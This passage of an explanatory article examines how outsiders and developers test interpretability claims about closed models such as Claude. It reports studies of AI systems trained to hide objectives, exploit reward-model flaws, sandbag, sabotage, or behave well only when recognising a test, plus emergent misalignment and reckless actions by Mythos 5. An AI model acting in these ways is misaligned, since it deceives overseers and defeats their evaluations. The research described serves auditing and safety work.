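| Correct answer "false" | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The last two rows reverse the original order, but they exaggerate the reversal because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers their correlation. The attribution figures are more reliable than the contrast with predictions, and they show partial agreement on the evidence behind an answer.

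A second experiment points to larger differences. The team rewrote the system prompt for 400 ANLI questions and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both closed models from OpenAI, had a prediction fidelity of about 0.84 to each other, but they reacted quite differently to the same change, with an r² between their shifts below 0.1.

### When to trust a surrogate

Questions differ widely around the 0.40 average. Chlenski and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen 2.5 14B, ranking the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. This ranking needs no data from GPT-4o. The two models had the same most influential sentence on 82% of the top third of questions and 47% of the rest. In the top third, a randomly chosen sentence would match GPT-4o's most influential one 29% of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words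 with the question would match it 63% of the time.

Ranking the questions by Qwen's confidence did not help. Most of the top third were questions that Qwen answered "true", and for those, one sentence often contains the answer. A "false" answer may depend on something the passage leaves out, in which case there is no sentence to delete.

The surrogate was least useful for explaining mistakes that it didn't share. When one of the six hosted models was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models' top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in Qwen's top third. Safety researchers will often want to explain cases like these, where a closed model does something harmful that the open one doesn't.

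Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because they lacked log-probabilities for those models, and estimating the log-odds by repeated sampling would multiply the cost of thousands of deletions. They warn that deleting sentences suits claims about which evidence a model uses but may not suit claims about circuits. High attribution fidelity between Qwen and Claude would make it only a little more likely that they share a rhyming circuit.

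### How much do four successes prove?

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers look for a mechanism in four open models and find it in all four. If every possible share of models with the mechanism, from none to all, seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next model has it is

(successes + 1) / (tests + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that a result holds in the closed model at 1/2 before any tests and at 5/6, or 83%, after four successes in four tests on open models. This assumes that the closed model comes from the same population as the open ones.

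The four results count for less if the open models have the same design and nearly the same training data. In the extreme case, finding the mechanism in one guarantees finding it in the others, so the four tests count as one and the chance is 2/3, or 67%. For cases in between, a common approximation for the number of independent tests is to divide the number of tests n by 1 + (n − 1)c, where c is the correlation between results. With c = 0.5, the four tests count as 1.6, and the chance is about 72%.

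The closed model may also differ from all four. Suppose there is an even chance that it belongs to the same population, and that if it does not, the tests give no information about it, so the chance that the result holds for it stays at 50%. The 83% then falls to 67%.

| The four open models | Worth, in tests | Closed model is of the same kind | Even chance that it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 | 83% | 67% |
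| Partly alike (c = 0.5) | 1.6 | 72% | 61% |
| Same data and design | 1 | 67% | 58% |

A result found in several open models is better evidence about a closed model if the open models resemble the closed one but differ from each other. Finding a mechanism in a Llama, a Qwen, a Gemma and GPT-OSS is therefore better evidence about Claude than finding it in four sizes of Qwen.

Failures to reproduce a result in open models are also evidence about closed ones. Ma and Rui found that the line break controlled the rhyme in one of 14 open models, and by Laplace's rule of succession the chance for a fifteenth would be 2/16, or about 13%. Haiku may be larger or better trained than most of those models, which would justify a higher estimate, but the case that it plans its rhymes at the line break has to rest mainly on Anthropic's own experiments.

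## What can be tested through a public API?

An open model gives only indirect evidence about Claude, because the two may differ inside. An outsider can test a claim on Claude itself if the claim has consequences for what Claude writes. This is behavioural corroboration, and all it requires is an account with the developer. It has four steps:

1. Write down the claimed mechanism, and at least one rival that would produce the same ordinary behaviour.
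2. Find prompts on which the claimed mechanism and the rival would lead to different outputs.
3. Estimate beforehand how often each output should appear under each mechanism, and add control prompts that ought to show no effect.
4. Run every prompt many times and compare.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2. Haiku's answer "Austin" to the Dallas question doesn't work as a test, because a memorised link between the two cities would produce the same answer.

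### If Haiku plans its rhymes

Anthropic claims that Haiku chooses a word such as "rabbit" at the line break and then builds the line towards it. Jacopin contrasts this with pure improvisation, in which a model picks the rhyming word only when it has to write it. Good rhymes are consistent with both accounts, and the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested often rhymed well with little planning.

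Banning a word should distinguish a model that plans its rhymes from one that improvises them. If a user forbids "rabbit", a model that had planned to end the line with that word should change the line from its first few words, while a model that improvises should open the line much as before and change only the ending. Any extra instruction can alter the wording, so the control is a ban on a word that doesn't rhyme with the first line. The tester then compares how often the opening words change under each ban.

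A weaker test is to delete the first line and the last word, then ask another model to guess the missing word. It should be easy to guess if the line was planned, but also if it was improvised, because an improviser picks a last word that suits what it has already written. The guesses therefore need a baseline, such as lines that the model began before anyone asked it to rhyme. Maar and colleagues ran a similar deletion test on open models, but nobody seems to have published either test for Haiku.

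### Two facts joined without writing the link

A much better test of the claim that models recall facts through an intermediate step came four months before the Haiku papers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) examined whether models combine two facts or simply remember that the start and end of the chain go together. They checked an older set of questions about celebrities against a public collection of training text. The celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in the text for 85% of the questions, including all 468 about the capital of a celebrity's country.

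They therefore built 7,232 new questions, such as one asking for the national anthem of the country where a given university is located. They kept a question only if its starting point and its answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion public documents. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with the name removed, and answers in which it wrote out the intermediate step. The score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knew both separate facts.

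| Intermediate step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

A memorised link can't easily explain the country scores, so both closed models probably combine the facts internally. That fits the Texas step in Haiku, where the intermediate is also a place. However, only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the intermediate, and the filters removed some of those for each model. Claude's training data is also private, so a public collection can only approximate it. Yang and colleagues also checked the country result against Google Search, and it remained.

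The year scores are a reason not to generalise from the Dallas example. GPT-4o scored 92.8% over all the questions when it could write out its steps and 7.6% when it could not, so it mostly knew how the facts fitted together but could rarely combine them without writing them out. Yang and colleagues found the intermediate country in the activations of an open model, Mistral 7B, more often than the intermediate year. In that model at least, the output scores matched a real internal difference.

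### Which sums should go wrong

Haiku's two routes for adding 36 and 59, one for the rough size and one for the last digit, should fail in different ways. If only the rough-size route fails, the answer should end in the right digit but be off by ten, for example 85. If only the last-digit route fails, the answer should be close to 95 but end in the wrong digit.

The method taught in school can also produce 85 if someone forgets to carry the 1. The sum 33 + 62 is more informative because it also makes 95 but has no carry to forget. An answer of 85 to that sum would be evidence of a rough estimate that went wrong. If a model rarely gets two-digit sums wrong, a tester would need many thousands of prompts to collect enough errors.

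Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, got plenty of errors by using longer numbers. They asked each of several models 10,000 sums, 100 for every length from 1 to 100 digits, and told it to write just the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few digits.
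- **Close carry.** The model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

Most of Opus 4.1's errors were close carries. The school method doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a careless person using it would miss the carry from 18 as easily as the carry from 10. The pattern fits a model that writes from left to right and has to estimate whether the digits it hasn't reached yet will produce a carry. Errors at different close carries were also largely independent. For example, a model that got 2% of them wrong would correctly answer a sum with 15 close carries about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵).

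A rough estimate of size could explain the close-carry errors, but so could the mechanism proposed in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), in which models add from left to right and look only one column ahead. Such a model can't tell whether a column whose digits add up to 9 will receive a carry from further right. But it should never go wrong when the next column's own digits add up to 10, because the carry is then certain, whereas a rough estimate could still miss it. Bie and colleagues include any incoming carry in their column totals, so they count a 9 that receives a carry together with a 10. Separating the two cases would be an easy next experiment.

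Their paper also cites work by Yaniv Nikankin and co-authors, who traced addition in open models, mainly Llamas, and found several independent mechanisms, each flawed, that together favour the right answer. These mechanisms resemble Haiku's parallel routes more closely than anything visible in the errors of Opus 4.1 does, but Opus 4.1 is a different model and was adding much longer numbers.

Errors can reveal some design details precisely. When Opus 4.1 misaligned numbers, it was most often by three digits. Anthropic's public token counter adds one token for every three digits, so the model evidently reads long numbers in groups of three. *Tokenization counts* (2024) had already found a similar pattern. When the answer was longer than the numbers being added, the model it tested always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The paper interprets such regular mistakes as a sign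 that the model uses an algorithm rather than loosely matching sums in its training data.

### If Haiku's account of its arithmetic is wrong

Haiku's explanation of how it adds described the method taught in school. If that explanation is accurate, its wrong answers should look like carrying mistakes. Somebody could ask the same model to do thousands of sums and explain its method, then check whether its wrong answers fit the explanation. The close-carry pattern suggests that Opus 4.1 would do badly on this test, though Bie and colleagues didn't ask it for explanations.

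An API user can also insert a wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own, such as "85" for 36 + 59, and ask the model how it got there. If the model fluently describes a calculation it never did, its explanations don't depend on having done the calculation.

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* tested a more general version with GPT-4, and the results depended heavily on the format of the question.

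A 2024 study had GPT-4 sort inputs into two classes by a simple rule and then state the rule. On the three rules where models did best, GPT-4 sorted every familiar kind of input correctly. It picked the right rule from a list every time, but stated it correctly in its own words only 72% of the time. The study calls such a test "necessary but insufficient", because a model that passes may only be writing the most likely description of the examples it was given.

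### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic gave the public an unusual chance to see the effects of steering when it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and put the resulting model on its chat site. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model advised a user with $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross it. Willison (2024) asked the model for a chocolate-covered pretzel recipe and reported the result in a short blog post, also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. The ingredients included a box of "Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks" and a gallon of seawater.

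The demo lasted about 24 hours. It showed that the steered model behaved as Anthropic's paper described, on questions that Anthropic hadn't chosen.

 

The Golden Gate Claude demo could not show how Anthropic had produced the behaviour. Anthropic stated that it had used neither a hidden instruction to play a bridge nor fine-tuning, but either could produce a chatbot obsessed with a bridge. A visitor could have looked for a difference by telling the model to stop mentioning the bridge, which should work better on a model instructed to play a part than on a steered one. Even a clear result would have been evidence only about the effect of turning up the latent. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the texts that activate the latent in ordinary Claude, and visitors could not see those. They also couldn't change the steering strength or try another latent for comparison.

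### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning lets outsiders change a closed model and observe how it behaves, which is as close as most of them get to an experiment on its internals. Betley and co-authors, working outside OpenAI, found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o. OpenAI later looked for the cause inside the model.

Controls in the fine-tuning experiments also test explanations of emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The secure-code result counts against the idea that any narrow fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, and the educational result against the idea that flawed code alone causes the effect. Both results fit OpenAI's persona account, but they fit equally well with the explanation that the model learns a general disregard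 for the user.

Other groups have repeated the behavioural part on the same closed model. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, along with two large Qwen models, on either insecure or secure code. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

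Outsiders are losing access to fine-tuning. OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers, and since July 2, 2026 it has refused new training jobs from organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, according to its *Deprecations*. Tessl, a software company, reports that business customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon's.

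### Why a failed prediction counts for more

Several mechanisms can produce the same text, so a successful prediction supports all of them. In an invented example based on the test that bans "rabbit", Haiku might choose its rhyme at the line break, as Anthropic claims (40% likely before the test), choose it one token earlier, at the last word of the first line (20%), or improvise (40%). The ban changes the opening of the line 95% of the time if Haiku plans the rhyme at either point, and 50% of the time if it improvises, because the ban disturbs an improviser's wording too.

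Each mechanism's updated probability is its starting probability times the chance of the result under that mechanism, divided by the sum of these products for all mechanisms. After a success, the products are 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the claimed mechanism, 0.20 for improvisation and 0.19 for the earlier choice, which sum to 0.77.

| Result | Chooses at the line break | Improvises | Chooses one token earlier |
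|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| One success | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| One failure | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| Ten successes | 67% | 0.1% | 33% |

One success is only weak evidence for the claim, because the likelihood ratio against improvisation is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. One failure has a ratio of 0.05/0.50, which cuts the odds tenfold. Both planners write the same text, so no number of successes can raise the probability of the claim above 67%. Only activations could show where the choice happens. A better test is one where success would be very unlikely under the rival explanations, as with the country questions, where a memorised link should have produced few right answers.

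A failed prediction doesn't always refute a claim either. Anthropic found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. If Haiku plans half the time and improvises otherwise, it would change the opening in about 72% of cases, and a single failure would cut the odds that it plans at all by only about half. A claim can be refuted this way only if it comes with a rough estimate of how often the mechanism operates.

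### Updates, hidden text and retired models

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that behavioural interpretability works on closed models "only in principle". Providers don't always announce changes to their models. GPT-4o had three dated versions when they wrote, and the name "GPT-4o" could later refer to a different one. Chat products may also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so two people running the same prompt may not be testing the same system. Testers can at least report the dated version they used and the day they ran the test.

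Hidden components, such as undisclosed tools and system prompts, matter most for tests of how a model computes. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python script and did far better at addition than the other models. They knew about the code, but an undisclosed calculator would make a model's errors useless as evidence about its circuits. Hidden system prompts cause a similar problem for the rhyme test, because an instruction about style could change the opening of a line. Anthropic is one of the few providers that publish any of their system prompts.

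Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. Yang and colleagues could discard answers in which a model wrote down the intermediate step, but a tester may miss that step if the provider hides the text a model writes before its answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can both reason in hidden text, so some of their addition errors may come from a written procedure rather than the kind of single pass that Anthropic traced in Haiku.

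Outsiders also lose API access to a model when Anthropic retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet on July 21, 2025, according to the AI Tools History Archive, which cites the company's documentation. It retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page, less than a year after publishing the circuits. It then set August 5, 2026 as the retirement date for Opus 4.1, the model used in both the addition study and the concept injection experiments. Anyone who wants to test Anthropic's claim about Haiku by banning "rabbit" now has to use a later Claude, and if that model improvises, the claim could still be true of Haiku.

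## How accurate are the methods when the right answer is known?

Readers who can't check a finding about Claude can still ask how often the method behind it gives the right answer. Researchers can measure this by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and seeing whether an investigator finds out, or by running an experiment that determines the cause of an odd behavior a model already shows.

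### The auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic reported a test of the first kind. Its researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to work out what was wrong with the model. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing about fifty such flaws, including giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

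Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark built on the same idea. Those three had the model's weights and training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send prompts through an API, as an ordinary customer does.

The game can't separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the training data, because the losing team had only API access and so had neither. Even so, the result is often taken as an argument for giving auditors the weights. The training documents described the flaws in plain English, and auditors of a commercial model shouldn't expect files that helpful. Anthropic had also trained the SAE for the game on those documents. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, it would have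 been the API team a quarter of the time.

Human teams can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave the game to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that the agent won 42% of the time, apparently when it could pool findings from many runs.

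### Public versions of the game

Outsiders can now repeat this kind of test. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Two methods that use only the model's outputs had partly worked on Anthropic's original. Having the model write the user's next message revealed something about its flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the Llama version after the researchers trained it to resist questioning.

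A public SAE for ordinary Llama was of some use. One latent was active on the synthetic documents and when the model exploited a flaw, such as by adding a country's population in brackets or urging the user to vote. But in the original Llama, the same latent responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text. Nobody played the game on this model, so it isn't known whether the latent would have led a team to the objective.

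AuditBench widened the test to 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. The four versions combined two ways of teaching the behaviour (example chats, or documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, so each success rate in the table below is based on 896 runs.

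| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's outputs. In each, a helper model writes varied inputs, runs them all, and gives the investigator the results. The same techniques gave the investigator no advantage over chat when it had to write the inputs itself. An outsider could use them on a closed model only if the API allowed enough control over the text the model receives, and chat APIs usually don't.

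Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing. On models given the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the average by three to four points.

In AuditBench, an SAE helped an investigator notice that one model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, because it could see from latents for AI governance what to ask about. However, it noticed in 15 runs with batches of fixed openings, so here too the SAE was not the best tool.

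In other cases the SAE gave a useful clue, but the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE listed latents for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. This failure could become less common as investigators improve, since the one used here, Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model even when the benchmark came out.

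### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often investigators wrongly flag a model that has none. Other auditing games have included such models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one correctly, and two when they could also train the models. Several detection methods gave false positives on harmless quirks. Probes on activations looked promising, but the investigators found them hard to calibrate and didn't trust them.

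Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested auditing on five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic and two harmless. A researcher who also audits models before real releases had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations from an automated agent, and he classified all five models correctly. The agent's own summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations got lost among thousands of others. The test didn't use interpretability, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so it shows only that Anthropic's usual audit would catch a model that sabotages openly.

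### Explanations tested by editing the prompt

Planted behaviour has an obvious drawback, which is that somebody planted it. In August 2026 Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried to get known answers for behaviour that models show on their own. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), came out of Anthropic and its Fellows programme and works in four steps:

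1. Run an open-weight model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigator agent edit the prompt in various ways, rerun the model after each edit, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and drop the weak cases.

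Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured rates as the truth, not the agent's written explanations. They turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought each one was worth testing.

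A second agent, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and one claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also call an interpretability tool up to five times. The tools are an SAE, an NLA and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

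| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

These figures are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. None of the tools improved any predictor's results, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions noticeably worse. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B and with more or fewer tool calls. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but it found nothing that worked.

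The predictors did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so these changes roughly cancelled out.

The claims are about causes, but the tools mostly describe topics. The NLA's descriptions identified the edited part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 3 of the 479 true claims that the researchers examined. In one case, Gemma was asked what goals streamers set and looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers. The predictor relied on this description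 and got the claim wrong. Without the NLA, it had noticed where the name appeared in the prompt.

CHIVE tests only tools that read activations. It excludes steering and activation patching, because changing the model's internals comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. The result therefore doesn't count against the swap of Texas for California in Haiku, where the researchers did intervene. It counts more directly against the NLA findings about Opus 4.6, although CHIVE tested the NLA that Anthropic released for Gemma. The code and data are public, so others can test different tools.

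Defenders of these tools often say the tools' real use is to suggest explanations nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues took the four examples in the NLA paper and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 to explain each behaviour from a short description. For every example, the NLA's explanation was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. One example was a fault that made Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian. Opus 4.1 attributed it to the right kind of bad training data on its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts. Another was planning in rhymes, but that explanation was published in March 2025, so a model may have remembered it.

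### Agreement with published findings

Memory is a larger problem for another common test, which checks whether an automated system rediscovers what human researchers have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 had to explain the parts of six circuits from earlier studies of open models. One was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose a later year, the task on which Goodfire tried out circuit tracing. The agent could design and run its own experiments, and a second model compared its explanations with the published ones. Its scores looked competitive, but a version that received one fixed batch of results and ran no experiments did about as well.

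When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about one of the circuits, it named individual attention heads and their published roles without running anything. A reader of its reports would not have suspected that it knew these details, because it never mentioned them while working on the task and its explanations mostly avoided the original terms. For other circuits, it could guess something close to the published answer.

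To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Claude's performance dropped substantially only when more than 70% of the results were scrambled. So its performance did depend on the real results, but Claude either remembered a good deal or could still detect the pattern despite a lot of noise.

The published answers were not always right either. An earlier study had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published answer would lose marks for rejecting that label.

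They propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For heads h₁ and h₂ the distance is

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (change after swapping where they look + change after swapping what they write)

where each change compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five circuits tested, and the human experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The experts did better, though even their groups are loose. The measure can show that heads belong together, but not that anyone has described their job correctly.

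In work on both Claude and open models, language models label most of the latents and transcoder features, and the newer labeling models were probably trained on Anthropic's papers. If such a model finds "planning" features in an open model, part of the agreement with Anthropic's results may come from that training.

### From planted cases to natural behaviour

A high score on planted behaviour probably overstates how accurate the tools are. Fine-tuning on one narrow quirk tends to leave the quirk's subject visible in the activations even when the prompt is about something else, so an investigator can look for concepts unrelated to the prompt. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

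Test results also depend on how a behavior was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to teach small models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the results of four interpretability techniques still varied widely between training methods. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had worked them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real model would pick one up. They were usually much harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's outputs. All the models had about a billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for a frontier model.

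In a comment on the forum version of the CHIVE post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, someone who appears to be Samuel Marks, the project's supervisor, calls CHIVE a fair test and says the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he reasonably expects interpretability to help most where a model's outputs can't show which explanation is right, as when a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test and doesn't say so. CHIVE excludes such cases by design, because it needs a prompt edit that reveals the answer.

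This is a fair point, but nobody has measured the tools' accuracy in the case that best supports using them. Success on a planted quirk shows that a method can work, but the success rate is weak evidence of how often it will work on a frontier model that picked up a behaviour in ordinary training. The CHIVE result is a closer guide for claims about why a model did something. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence", and that applies to Anthropic's own claims about Claude unless an experiment on the model backs them up.

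## How do developers use interpretability to argue that a model is safe?

Anthropic uses interpretability findings when it decides whether to release a model. Since 2025 it has included them in its system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that developers publish with new models. Most of these findings address the possibility that a model behaves well in a test only because it recognises the test.

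Checking the model's words for mentions of a test doesn't solve this. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) more often when a task looked like a test. They resampled one model's reasoning until they detected no mention of being tested. The model still used type hints 7% more often in tests, and in a smaller model the gap was 65%.

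### From Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5

Anthropic compared the activity of SAE features at different points in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, this comparison showed a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness on the tests for misaligned behaviour. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness during such tests, Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The 0% figure was too optimistic, unless the subtraction itself caused some of the misbehaviour.

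Anthropic used the same two methods on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It then monitored internals on a larger scale in Mythos Preview and later in Opus 4.7. It had offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners in spring 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that its internals indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words. It nevertheless rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

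For its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, OpenAI looked for deception mainly by having a monitor read the text of the model's reasoning. OpenAI proposed its toxic persona latent as an early warning, but in a research paper, not as evidence for releasing a particular model. Google DeepMind has used probes on Gemini's activations as safeguards to detect requests for help with misuse, and it can measure how many harmful requests they catch. Anthropic's findings about awareness are harder to validate because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised.

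### Suppressing the recognition of a test in Opus 4.6

In the steering test for Opus 4.6, researchers try to make the model treat a test as an ordinary conversation, then check whether it behaves worse. They start with pairs of prompts, one indicating a test and one not, and record the residual stream at every layer:

- direction at layer l: v(l) = h(l, test prompt) − h(l, ordinary prompt)
- steered activation: h′(l) = h(l) − 0.1 · s · v(l)

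The number s is the same for all layers. Anthropic chose it so that steering at a strength of 1.0 would subtract a vector as long as the average activation vector in the middle layer. The team used a strength of 0.1 because it was roughly the highest that didn't produce strange outputs. If the average length were 100, for example, steering would subtract a vector of length 10 in that layer. A subtraction at one layer carries over into later ones through the running sum, so the combined push can be larger than you would expect from a strength of 0.1.

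The team tried four directions. One, "Testing vs. Conversation", came from the sentences "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user". Another contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones, and the other two came from a varied set of system prompts. As controls, the team also subtracted directions derived from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

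| Test | Result when the team suppressed evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Automated audit, in which another AI stages conversations and a grader scores them | Moderately more misaligned behaviour with "Testing vs. Conversation", much smaller effects with the other three |
| Sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime, blackmail | Near zero throughout |
| Helping to deceive a user, flattering a user | Near zero throughout |
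| Biology questions (LAB-Bench) | No significant change |

The biology questions tested whether the model was deliberately underperforming on a dangerous subject. In the audit, steering most increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the effects were modest and that Opus 4.6 might help with harmful requests somewhat more often in real use than in its tests.

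The near-zero blackmail rate under steering is less reassuring than it looks, because the model often still recognised the test without saying so. The team checked whether steering had worked by running an early version of the NLA verbalizer on 50 tokens per blackmail transcript. Without steering, the verbalizer's descriptions very often mentioned a test when Opus had not. Steering nearly eliminated Opus's own mentions of a test, but descriptions that mentioned one when Opus had not remained fairly common.

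Anthropic also repeated the comparison of SAE features between stages of training, which is a form of model diffing. Researchers inspected the features whose activity had changed most:

- Features for AI in science fiction became less active on the blackmail-type tests. Anthropic suggests that the model associates these scenarios with fiction less than before.
- Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests.
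- Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of flattery.
- A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of tests, and Anthropic offers no explanation.

Anthropic inspected Opus 4.6's top features and saw no particularly concerning pattern. This is weak evidence that training did no harm, because six of OpenAI's ten misalignment latents in GPT-4o ranked outside the top 200 by change in activity.

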